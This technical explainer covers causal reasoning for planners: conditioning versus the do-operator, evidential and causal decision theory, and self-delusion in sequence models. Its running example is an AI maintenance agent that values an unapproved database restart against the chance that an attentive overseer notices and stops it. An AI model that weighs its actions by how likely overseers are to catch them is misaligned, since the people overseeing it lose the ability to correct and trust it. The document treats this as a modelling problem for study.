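# How a planner can represent "what if I did B" without distorting its model of the people around it

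## The problem, with a worked example: a planner and its overseer

A world model predicts what follows from each action an agent might take. It can be written by hand or learned from data. A planner is the part of the agent that compares actions by running them through the world model. For example, a chess program looks several moves ahead, and a robot simulates a grasp before it moves its arm.

The scheme is harder to apply when the modelled world contains people who watch the agent, because they draw conclusions from what it does and act on those conclusions. A planner considering an unusual action therefore has to predict what onlookers would conclude from it. The way the planner enters the action into the world model can also change what the simulated onlookers seem to know. An example with one agent and one human overseer is enough to show the difficulty.

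### World models and planners

The first planners used world models that programmers wrote by hand. In 1971, according to *Business World Model* (2026), Fikes and Nilsson encoded each action as an operator with preconditions and effects, so planning became a search through changes of state. Learned models followed around 1990. Schmidhuber used recurrent neural networks to model an environment's dynamics, and Sutton's Dyna architecture learned a model from experience and planned using simulated experience.

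The phrase now covers much more. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and adds that even an action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. The sense that matters for planning is narrower. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines a world model as one that takes the history of an interaction and, optionally, a sequence of candidate actions, and predicts how the task-relevant parts of the environment may evolve. A convincing video does not meet that standard by itself, since it may still get the effects of a robot's actions wrong.

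Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, set a similar test called "intervention sensitivity". If someone edits the action or the premise, the predicted future should change in a stable and meaningful direction. They also keep the planner separate from the world model. The policy and the reward use the model's predictions but are not part of it.

Current software agents illustrate the division. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) prompts a language model to act as a world model and predict what the agent will observe next, given the agent's current state and a proposed action. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent first tries its software tool calls in a world model and revises its plan based on the simulated replies. Both systems give the model the proposed action without any account of what led the agent to choose it. This omission hardly matters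 for a call that lists the available networks, but it matters a great deal when the model includes someone who would wonder why the agent did what it did.

An agent may also plan without a separate module of this kind. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm that extracts the model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, though the model extracted from them is less accurate. These theorems show that a capable agent's behaviour carries information about consequences, but not how the agent evaluates an action it rarely takes.

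### The maintenance agent

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers can take one of two actions. Action A is to file a routine report, which is worth 6. Action B is to restart a database without asking anyone. The restart is worth 10 if the agent is sound and 0 if it is malfunctioning. The chance of a malfunction is 0.02, and neither the planner nor the overseer can observe one directly.

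The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A sound agent does B with probability 0.01, and a malfunctioning one with probability 0.5. When either agent doesn't do B, it files the report.

The overseer is a human who can stop the agent. With probability 0.6, the overseer is attentive and sees which action the agent took. An attentive overseer who is more than 20% sure of a malfunction stops the agent. The stop comes after the action, so it subtracts 20 from whatever the action earned. An inattentive overseer sees nothing and lets the agent carry on.

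Researchers have studied similar set-ups for a decade. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The human usually has some chance to observe the robot and learn what it may do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the human and the machine private observations, so each decides without knowing what the other has seen. The maintenance example is simpler in one respect, because the action is the only evidence the overseer gets.

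The overseer's 0.6 probability of paying attention also matters for safety. Carey's *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* studies shutdown games in which an AI system is certain not to harm its overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. An overseer who looks up six times in ten does not meet the vigilance condition, so the planner has to allow both for the overseer looking up and for the overseer not looking up.

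### The causal graph

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Each node has a table that gives the probability of its values for each combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete course of events. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) explains that the arrows in a causal network show which variables can respond when someone changes a variable from outside, because such a change cannot affect anything upstream, whereas a network that isn't causal only summarises correlations.

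The maintenance example needs five nodes.

| Node | Arrows come from | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the agent | none | malfunctioning with probability 0.02 |
| Action | condition | B with probability 0.01 if sound, 0.5 if malfunctioning |
| Attention of the overseer | none | attentive with probability 0.6 |
| Stop | action, attention | stop if attentive and more than 20% sure of a malfunction |
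| Payoff | condition, action, stop | 6 for A; 10 or 0 for B; minus 20 after a stop |

The row for the action is the agent's policy. The agent's condition has arrows to both the action and the payoff, so it is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the action and something else the planner wants to predict. In a log of past occasions, restarts would look worse than they are for a sound agent, because malfunctioning agents would have performed about half of them.

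No arrow runs directly from the agent's condition to the stop, so the overseer can learn of a malfunction only through the agent's action. Hammond and colleagues use a game with the same structure. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system sees the worker's education but not their temperament. A job offer adds 5 to either kind of worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm can therefore learn something about a worker's temperament from whether they have a degree.

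The overseer's model of the agent, meaning what the overseer believes about the agent's policy, has no node of its own. It is part of the rule for the stop, where it determines how suspicious an observed action makes the overseer. This model is explicit in research on observer-aware planning. In Miura and Zilberstein's framework, which *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) takes up, an agent has a hidden type, such as a goal or a capability. The planner uses a function that gives the observer's belief about the type after any history of states and actions. In most of their cases, the function applies Bayes' rule to the policy that the observer expects from each type. All of this describes the observer as the agent perceives it, so the planner can be wrong about the observer.

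In the maintenance example, the types are "sound" and "malfunctioning". The overseer's model of the agent is correct, in that the overseer expects restarts at exactly the rates in the table.

### What an attentive overseer concludes from a restart

Imagine 10,000 occasions. The agent is malfunctioning on 200 of them and restarts the database on 100 of those. It is sound on the other 9,800 and restarts the database on 98 of those. An overseer who sees a restart is therefore looking at one of 198 cases, and in 100 of them the agent is malfunctioning. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

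P(malfunction | B) = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0100 / 0.0198 ≈ 0.505

Before the restart, the odds were 49 to 1 that the agent was sound. A restart is fifty times as likely from a malfunctioning agent, so seeing one raises the overseer's probability of a malfunction from 0.02 to 0.505. This is above the threshold of 0.2, so an attentive overseer stops the agent. A routine report lowers the probability from 0.02 to about 0.010, and the overseer doesn't intervene.

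The agent's real policy affects this calculation only through what the overseer believes about it. An overseer who thought that sound agents restart databases one time in ten would arrive at 0.093 and let the restart pass. A restart leads to a stop only if the overseer expects sound agents to restart databases less than about 4% of the time.

### Three things in the word "action"

The agent nearly always files the report. Its planner now has to work out what would happen if the agent restarted the database instead. An ordinary restart combines three things, and the planner's question separates them.

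When the agent restarts the database, the database goes down and comes back up, and any program that depends on it has to wait. These effects are the same whatever led to the restart. A world model that contained only servers would need to represent only these effects.

The planner can also go wrong in what it infers from the action. A restart is evidence of a malfunction, and a planner that counted its own hypothetical restart as evidence would raise its estimate of the probability of a malfunction from 0.02 to 0.505, just as the overseer does. But the planner is only considering a restart and has not observed one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If this agent learned that it had taken the best action, it would pay a significant sum to have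 itself reset, because it would infer that cosmic rays had compromised it. This reasoning can lead the agent to rate the poor action as the better one. Soares and Fallenstein call the correlation between the best action and cosmic rays spurious, because it concerns what might cause the action rather than what the action would achieve.

Finally, the overseer makes an inference without seeing the planner's deliberations. The overseer sees a restart, applies a model of how such agents behave, and arrives at 0.505. This inference is a fact about the world, and the planner has to predict it as it would predict the state of a disk, even if it has good reasons not to draw the same inference about itself.

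A watching human makes "what if I did B" a harder question because the arrow from the agent's condition to its action then has two uses. The planner uses it to estimate its own condition, and the overseer uses it in their reasoning. The planner may want to disregard the arrow for its own purposes while the overseer, inside the same model, still relies on it. Without an overseer, the planner could cut or keep the arrow and would face only one set of consequences.

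*Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research), uses a courtroom example to show how easily such suppositions go wrong. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that the accused took part in a brawl, and the judge tells the jury to disregard it. A juror then supposes that the accused was never in the brawl. But the juror still remembers the outburst and the judge's reaction, and the best remaining explanation for them may be a conspiracy against the accused, which would make the accused innocent. The judge did not intend the jury to reason this way. Fixing a node's value doesn't settle which of people's reactions to that node should stay in place, and the planner with an overseer has to settle that too.

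### Two errors about the overseer

The planner can go wrong about the overseer in two ways. The effect of each is easier to see if the planner's own estimate of the probability of a malfunction stays at 0.02 for now, though whether it should stay there is a separate dispute. The restart then earns 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 on average, before accounting for a stop. The real overseer is attentive with probability 0.6 and will stop the agent in that case, which subtracts 0.6 × 20 = 12 on average. The restart is therefore worth −2.2, compared with 6 for the report, so the agent should file the report.

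**The simulated overseer knows about the intervention.** The simulated human reasons as if someone had explained that the action was an intervention, written do(B), which sets the action from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. An overseer who knew this would not see a restart as evidence of a malfunction. The simulated overseer's belief in a malfunction therefore stays at 0.02, the simulated overseer doesn't stop the planner, and the planner values the restart at 9.8. But nobody has told the real overseer about an intervention.

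*SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang et al., 2026) describes one way such a leak can arise. A world model has to track everybody's hidden state to predict what happens next. If it stores all of this in one representation and predicts every person's response from the whole of it, the predictions may give people information they would not have in reality. The *SocialDreamer* system therefore keeps a separate record for each participant and predicts each response only from what that participant can access. On SOTOPIA-Hard, a test of social tasks, it scored 4.49 for achieving goals, against 3.44 for a language model that answered directly and 3.58 for an earlier look-ahead method. The comparison covers the whole system, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from keeping people's information separate.

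**The planner can also treat the overseer as blind.** It changes the action in its model but leaves the overseer's belief as it was on an ordinary day, so the simulated human does not react to an action that a real human would see. As before, no stop follows and the restart comes out at 9.8.

*Social World Models* (2025) guards against part of this by predicting the other agents' actions before it updates the state of the world. Sun and colleagues add a stage in which the other agents perceive the proposed action and revise their beliefs before they respond. To illustrate the need for consistency, they describe one agent pressing a button that opens a door half the time while another agent watches. A model that samples the state of the door and the watcher's belief independently will produce futures in which the door is open but the watcher, looking straight at it, believes it is shut. A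 planner that assumes the overseer can't see its action makes the same mistake.

Both errors give 9.8 here, so you can't tell from the planner's final figure which one occurred. You could tell by asking the simulated overseer whether the database had restarted. An overseer treated as told would say yes, and might postpone the nightly backup because of the restart, but would still not be suspicious. An overseer treated as blind would have noticed nothing. The planner's model should withhold what the told overseer shouldn't know and supply the observation that the blind overseer lacks.

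The planner becomes too confident in B because both errors leave out B's effect on the payoff through the overseer's suspicion. In this example, a sound agent's restart can do harm only through that suspicion. The bias reverses when an action earns approval instead. If the hiring firm drew no conclusion from a degree, university would be a pure cost of 1 or 2 to the worker, so a worker who planned on that assumption would undervalue going.

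The size of the mistake also depends on how unusual the action is. If sound agents restarted databases on only one occasion in a thousand, and the overseer knew this, a restart would raise the overseer's belief in a malfunction to 0.91. Both errors would still leave the simulated overseer unsuspicious. So the simulated overseer differs most from the real one for actions that a sound agent hardly ever takes, and the planner has the least past experience with those actions to correct its mistake.

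## Conditioning on the action: the planner takes its own choice as evidence

The most direct way to predict the outcome of B with a probabilistic model is to condition on B, which means computing P(outcome | B), the distribution of outcomes over the occasions on which B happens. Conditioning treats B as evidence and updates every probability in the model, including the probabilities of B's possible causes.

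### The restart with nobody watching

Suppose first that the maintenance agent has no overseer, so nobody can stop it. A planner that conditions on B assigns a malfunction the overseer's probability of 0.505. It scores the restart at 0.495 × 10 = 4.95, below the report's 6, so it files the report.

Restarting a database does not break the agent that does it. A planner that kept its original estimate of 0.02 would score the restart at 9.8.

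Someone who read in a log that an unknown agent had restarted a database should expect 4.95 from the restart. The planner is still deciding whether to restart the database, so it has no past restart to draw conclusions from.

Decision theorists call the two calculations evidential and causal. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) explains that evidential decision theory weights the value of each state of the world by P(state | action), while causal decision theory weights it by P(state). Here the state is the agent's condition, so the theories differ only over whether to use 0.505 or 0.02.

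The mistake can also reinforce itself. Conditioning favours the restart only if sound agents restart databases on more than about 1.5% of occasions. At the actual rate of 1%, the planner rejects the restart. If such rejections brought the rate down to 0.1%, the restart's score would fall to about 0.9. If no agent ever restarted a database, P(outcome | B) would be undefined, because computing it would mean dividing by zero. Soares and Fallenstein raise this last problem against evidential reasoning in general. An agent that is certain not to take its best action can't use conditional probabilities to discover that the action is best.

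With the overseer back in the model, conditioning correctly predicts that the overseer would react to the restart with suspicion, so it avoids both errors about the overseer. But the planner also treats its choice to restart as a reason to suspect itself, so it values the restart at 4.95 − 12 = −7.05 when the true value is −2.2. It files the report, which happens to be the right choice. If the overseer looked up only one time in ten, the restart would be worth 9.8 − 2 = 7.8, and the agent should do it. Conditioning would value it at only 2.95, and the agent would still file the report.

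### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* how the same mistake arises in sequence models. These models learn to predict the next item in a record and can act by carrying out whatever action they predict. A language model that writes its own side of a conversation works this way.

The paper's smallest example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. It predicts the expert perfectly, and when it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there.

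Now the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks at random, using the probabilities it has learned. Suppose it picks box 1 and then conditions on that choice:

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding a prize, and it would have done the same after picking box 2. Half the time the box will contain a frog, which the model gave probability zero. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model learned what an opened box implies only from cases where the expert chose the box based on where the prize was, and it applies the same inference to its own choice, which doesn't depend on the prize's location.

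Treating the choice as an intervention removes the delusion. The model keeps its belief of ½ about the location, and so it expects a prize with probability ½. The two methods differ by a single factor in the belief that the model holds after it has acted and seen the result:

- Conditioning: P(location | action, result) ∝ P(location) × P(action | location) × P(result | location, action)
- Intervening: P(location | do(action), result) ∝ P(location) × P(result | location, action)

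An intervening model still learns from what it finds in the box. It only stops learning from the fact that it opened it.

Dropping that factor is correct only because the prize's location is set before the agent chooses. If someone watched which box the agent opened and then always hid the prize in that box, the records would look the same, but opening box 1 would be a very good reason to expect a prize there. A model therefore can't determine from the records alone which calculation to use. If the model can see the location before it acts, the two calculations agree. The rules of the do-operator give the general conditions under which this happens.

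Ortega and colleagues also ran a longer version with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert, who knows the best arm, pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model of this expert played twenty rounds without being told which arm was best. It settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs where it conditioned on its own actions, and came to favour the best arm in all three runs where its actions were treated as interventions.

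Three runs only illustrate the pattern, but the probabilities explain it. When a model conditions on its own action, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that the arm is the best by six (0.6 against 0.1). Getting no reward divides those odds by three. The net effect is to double them, so the model becomes more confident in the arm even after an unrewarded pull.

### Teaching a model to treat its own actions differently

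A designer who knows the causal graph can leave the extra factor out. Ortega and colleagues note that conventional reinforcement learning has no such factor, because it treats an action as a setting that selects a distribution over outcomes and doesn't model how probable the action was. A model that learns actions and observations together as one stream of symbols has to learn the difference between them.

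Their proposal trains the agent with two error signals. The agent plays the task while an expert who knows the hidden state watches. In factual teaching, the agent predicts each observation before it arrives, and the trainer scores the prediction against what happens. In counterfactual teaching, the agent predicts the expert's next action, samples its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals what it would have done at that point, and the trainer scores the agent's prediction against that answer. This is called counterfactual because the expert's action is never carried out.

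In the game with the boxes, an agent trained like this opens a box at random and finds a frog half the time, so the factual signal penalises any certainty about a prize. The choices stored in its memory are unrelated to the hidden location, so it has no correlation to learn. Ortega and colleagues show that, with enough training and a flexible enough model, the agent learns to treat its past actions as interventions and its past observations as evidence when it makes predictions.

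The expert has to be present throughout training. If the agent has only recordings of an expert, training fails the first time it picks a different action from the recorded one, because the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that starts with the agent's action doesn't help, since the expert may have been facing a different hidden state in it. Adding more recordings doesn't fix this. Ortega and colleagues left the problem open.

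### A planner that expects its own later mistakes

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related failure in which the hidden variable is the agent's identity. A model trained on many agents learns that a move is evidence about who is playing, and so about how well that player will continue. When the model makes the move itself, it still predicts how an average player would continue. The paper calls this predictor-policy incoherence.

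Their example is a game of three rounds in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability ½, and everything else loses. The best plan is to play three diamonds.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Players who start with a diamond win one time in four, and those who start with a heart win one time in two, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond. A common way to turn such a model into an agent is to condition it on winning and play the moves it predicts. This agent starts with a heart two times out of three. But if it started with a diamond, it would always play the two more diamonds needed to win, because every winner who started with a diamond did so. The agent favors the heart because of mistakes that random players make after a diamond, even though it would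 not make those mistakes itself.

The maintenance agent could fail in the same way. If a restart were safe only when followed by a check of the backups, and malfunctioning agents usually skipped that check, a planner that conditioned on the restart would expect itself to skip the check too.

To remedy this, Douglas and colleagues retrain the model on games it has played itself. In the card game, each round of retraining on the agent's own wins doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability of that start rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on. They prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any finite task that ends in success or failure, provided the initial policy gives every action some probability in every state. If the original agents never took an action, its probability stays at zero through every round of retraining.

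They tested the remedy on two games with small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The first was a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings for ten of them were the same in every game, while those for the other five changed and were known only to the expert players. After training on expert games, a model that had flipped the last switches predicted that the lock would open, because it always opened for experts. The researchers measured the gap between the predicted and true probabilities of success as a divergence, which is zero when the two agree. Retraining on the model's own games reduced the divergence from 1.386 to 0.177. The model had mostly stopped overestimating its chances, but the share of locks it opened rose only slightly, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

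The other game was tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random. The model was a Decision Transformer, which receives the desired result at the start of a game and predicts moves that fit that result. It first learned from all 255,168 possible games. The researchers then asked it for wins and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Model, asked for a win | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
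|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| Retrained once | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| Retrained twice | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, but incoherence fell after the first retraining and went back up after the second. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence vanishes in the limit. However, it makes the higher scores weak evidence that reducing incoherence improved play. Retraining also has a practical drawback for a planner, because it requires the agent to actually take the unusual action many times, while planning is meant to predict what would happen without taking it.

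### Evidence from language-model agents

A language model reads its own earlier words as part of the text it continues. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that guesses at random that Maxwell wrote a certain paper. The model then reads that name in the preceding text and continues as though an informed person had written it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by rewriting models' histories. The task was to keep a running sum, looking up each number in a list that the model could always see. The researchers planted wrong answers in the earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100, counting only whether the latest step was right. Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were almost perfectly accurate after a clean history, were less accurate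 after a faulty one. Although the planted errors gave no information about the numbers in the list, they suggested that the one doing the sums was unreliable, which is the inference behind predictor-policy incoherence.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted these models from continuing the text to succeeding at the task, or that earlier turns may influence them less because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. The first explanation would fit Douglas and colleagues' remedy, while the second would concern the model's input.

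Experiments with slot machines come closer to Ortega and colleagues' example. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models histories that repeated one action many times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from training on recorded text. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more, though still less than they should. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), similarly trained agents matched standard slot-machine algorithms overall, but were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring early and fail badly.

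Language models can treat their own earlier words as evidence, but they don't always trust them more than a user's. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put an opinion opposed to the model's usual one into a conversation with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models switched sides in 28% of responses when the opinion appeared as their own earlier answer and in 18% when it came from the user, compared with under 5% when it was absent. On coding problems, however, wrong suggestions from the user did more harm than wrong answers attributed to the model.

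In the same study, ordinary reinforcement learning did little to protect small models from mistakes in their history. Adding planted mistakes to the training raised accuracy by 43% over ordinary reinforcement learning when the mistakes appeared as the model's own. Training a model on its own output seems to help only if the training includes the situations in which the delusion occurs. Even then, the models did not reliably get better at correcting errors they had actually made.

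*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested agents that did household tasks in a text game and imagined the result of each candidate action before choosing. Llama-8B imagined success for 86% of the actions that in fact failed. Over 1,590 decisions, showing three models the true results improved their choices by 8 to 11 percentage points, while their own imagined results changed them by 1.2 points at most. This resembles the model that expects a prize in whichever box it opens. People who write about taking a mug from a shelf have usually seen a mug there, so a model trained on their writing may treat taking the mug as evidence that it is there. But a model that didn't know when an action is possible would make the same errors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

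### The tickle defence

Evidentialists have a reply to the charge that conditioning makes an agent draw absurd conclusions about itself. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes the basic disagreement. Causal theorists hold that an action under an agent's control should not change the agent's beliefs about things the action can't affect. Evidentialists answer that if the action is more likely in some hidden states than in others, it is evidence about those states, regardless of what causes what. The philosopher Ellery Eells added that an agent normally knows why it is inclined to act, so the action gives it no further evidence.

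Khan explains the argument with an imaginary gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking is harmless. Smoking is then a sign of cancer, and a naive evidentialist abstains. But Eells held that the gene can influence the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Call a full description of these T. For an agent that knows T, the gene makes no further difference to the choice:

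P(smoke | T, gene) = P(smoke | T, no gene)

It follows that P(gene | T, smoke) = P(gene | T). Someone who has noticed the craving already has evidence of having the gene, and lighting the cigarette adds no more. The name "tickle" comes from a thought experiment in which the telltale sign is a tickle in the agent's little finger.

The maintenance agent can have a tickle too. Suppose a malfunction leads to restarts only by producing an urge that the planner can detect, and that 1% of sound agents and 50% of malfunctioning ones have it. Without the urge, sound and malfunctioning agents restart a database at the same very low rate. A planner that finds no urge puts the probability of a malfunction at about 0.010. Conditioning on a restart doesn't change that probability, so without an overseer the restart scores 9.9 and the planner chooses it.

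A planner that does find the urge raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.505 before it considers any action. It then scores the restart at 4.95 and files the report, this time correctly. A causal planner with the same self-knowledge would get the same score. A planner should revise its prior when it learns something about itself, then hold it fixed while comparing actions.

For a learned planner, the defence works when the planner's model includes everything that determines the choice. This is like the case of the visible prize, except that the model includes the agent's own motives instead of the contents of the boxes. A program that scores each action, records the scores and always takes the highest-scoring one comes close to meeting this condition, as long as it records the scores accurately and the fault is in the scores.

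It fails if the fault lies outside the planner's motives. Khan notes that Eells assumed the common cause would not change the agent's decision rule. A malfunction may well change that rule, or may alter the action after the planner has finished, and then innocent motives are weak evidence that the planner is working properly. Soares and Fallenstein's agent that acts well only when cosmic rays hit it is an example.

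The planner may also not know its motives. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives two conditions under which the defence breaks down. One is that the agent sees itself as one of a class of agents that decide in a similar way, and the other is that it lacks an effective self-model. Current language models appear to have little self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions of their own behaviour across nine tests correlated at only 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about capable AI agents in general gave 0.28. Such a model has a general theory of how AI systems behave, without special access to its own reasons.

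Imitators can also treat their own choices as if the expert had made them. The model in the box game opens box 1 because of a random draw, so it should learn nothing from that choice. But it learned what choices indicate from an expert who had better reasons, and the records left those reasons out. Retraining on the model's own actions helps because the choices in the new data were made for the model's reasons instead of the expert's.

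The defence can fail even when self-knowledge is perfect. In XOR blackmail, an honest and reliable predictor writes to Eve, an evidential agent, about a possible termite infestation in her house. The predictor sends the letter only if either Eve has termites or she will pay, but not both. Once she has received it, Eve can infer from paying that she has no termites, so she pays, although paying has no effect on whether she has them. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) points out that she pays even if she knows her own mind completely. The letter links the termites to the payment itself, so there is no intervening craving or urge for her to notice.

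Khan finds another limit in cases where someone predicts the agent's choice and acts against it. Simon Huttegger had rebuilt the tickle defence as a process in which the agent's growing awareness of its own leanings gradually removes the link between its choice and the state of the world. This process makes evidential and causal theory agree in Newcomb's problem, the standard case of a reliable predictor. Khan considers a case where Death has an appointment with Tereza in either Damascus or Aleppo and is good at foreseeing where she will be. Each time she leans towards one city, the other looks safer. Khan shows that the outcome depends on exactly how her awareness grows, and the theory gives no firm reason to prefer one way over another.

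Where the defence succeeds, it corrects only the planner's view of itself. The overseer sees a restart but cannot see that the urge was absent, so still arrives at 0.505. With the original overseer back, a planner without the urge should value the restart at 9.9 − 12 = −2.1 and file the report. If the planner instead entered "no urge" into its model as a fact available to everyone in the model, the simulated overseer would stay calm and the planner would again value the restart at 9.9.

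## Graph surgery: setting the action with the do-operator

Conditioning misleads the planner because it lets the choice of B change the planner's beliefs about what caused that choice. Judea Pearl's do-operator avoids this by editing the model first. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes how do(x) deletes the function that normally determines a variable, puts the constant x in its place and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. On a causal graph, this cuts every arrow into the variable, which is why it is called "graph surgery".

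### The truncated factorisation

In the maintenance example, the probability of a complete course of events is a product of five factors, one for each node:

P(condition) × P(action | condition) × P(attention) × P(stop | action, attention) × P(payoff | condition, action, stop)

Surgery strikes out the factor for the action and writes B wherever the action appears in the others:

P(condition, attention, stop, payoff | do(B)) = P(condition) × P(attention) × P(stop | B, attention) × P(payoff | condition, B, stop)

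*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) states the truncated factorisation for any set of variables Y that someone sets to values y. The probability of an outcome consistent with y is the product of P(variable | its parents) over the variables outside Y, and any other outcome has probability zero.

Conditioning on B keeps the factor for the action, which raises the probability of a malfunction to 0.505. The do-operator removes that factor, so the probability stays at 0.02. It keeps the factor for the stop, so an attentive overseer who sees a restart still stops the agent, and the restart gets its true value of −2.2.

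A planner can also swap in a new factor instead of a constant, which Hammond and colleagues call a soft intervention. A plan to restart the database with probability 0.1, whatever its condition, would be worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2.2) = 5.18.

### Three rules for moving between seeing and doing

A planner that learns from records has only ordinary probabilities, so it needs to know when it can use them in place of interventional ones. Pearl's do-calculus (1995) gives three rules for deciding this. Each depends on whether two variables are d-separated, meaning that every path between them in the graph is blocked. Observing the middle variable of a chain (X → W → Y) or a fork (X ← W → Y) blocks the path. A collider (X → W ← Y) blocks the path by itself, but observing W or any of its effects opens it.

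In the rules below, "Y ⊥ Z | X, W" means that Y and Z are d-separated given X and W. X and W may be empty.

- **Rule 1, ignoring an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X.
- **Rule 2, exchanging an intervention for an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X or out of Z.
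- **Rule 3, ignoring an intervention.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W.

All three rules apply to the maintenance agent. By rule 3, P(malfunction | do(B)) = P(malfunction) = 0.02, because once the arrow into the action is gone, the only paths between the action and the agent's condition run through the payoff, which is a collider. By rule 1, P(stop | do(B), condition) = P(stop | do(B)). The overseer can't see the agent's true condition, so knowing it doesn't help predict the overseer's reaction once we know that the agent has restarted the database.

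Rule 2 gives P(stop | do(B)) = P(stop | B) = 0.6. The planner can therefore predict the overseer's reaction to a restart from the record of past restarts, including those by malfunctioning agents. This works because the overseer reacts to what is visible, and an imposed restart looks the same as any other.

This depends on the overseer having no other source of information about the agent. If the overseer could also read an error log that fills with warnings during malfunctions, there would be an open path from the action back to the condition, then through the log to the stop. Past restarts would then have come with more alarming logs than the planner's restart, so the records would overstate how suspicious the overseer would be of the planner's restart.

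For the payoff, rule 2 fails even without a log. With the arrows out of the action removed, the action and the payoff still share the agent's condition as a common cause, so conditioning gives −7.05 and surgery gives −2.2. According to *Front-door Reducibility* (2025), the graphical conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, in the sense that each equality holds in every model with a given graph only if its condition is met. The numbers may still agree in a particular model when the condition fails.

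Suppose the planner learns from a diagnostic that it is sound. The planner has now observed the common cause, which blocks the path through it, so rule 2 applies: P(payoff | do(B), sound) = P(payoff | B, sound). Conditioning and intervening both give the restart a value of 10 − 12 = −2. In general, the two methods agree once the planner has observed every common cause of its action and the outcome, as when the prize is visible in the box game. They also agree if it has instead observed a variable on the path between the common cause and the action, such as the craving in the tickle defence.

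### Adjusting for the agent's condition

When the planner can't observe its own condition, it may still have records in which somebody diagnosed other agents afterwards. In the earlier example of 10,000 occasions, the 98 restarts by sound agents earned −2 on average, and the 100 by malfunctioning agents earned −12, counting the stops in both cases. The plain average over all 198 is −7.05.

That average gives malfunctioning agents slightly more than half of the weight, because they did slightly more than half of the restarts. The planner wants to know what a restart would earn for an agent with a 2% chance of a malfunction, so it should use that weight instead:

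P(payoff | do(B)) = Σ P(payoff | B, condition) × P(condition), summed over the two conditions

The result is 0.98 × (−2) + 0.02 × (−12) = −2.2. This calculation is called back-door adjustment, after the paths that begin with an arrow pointing into the action. It works with any set of variables that blocks all such paths and contains no effect of the action.

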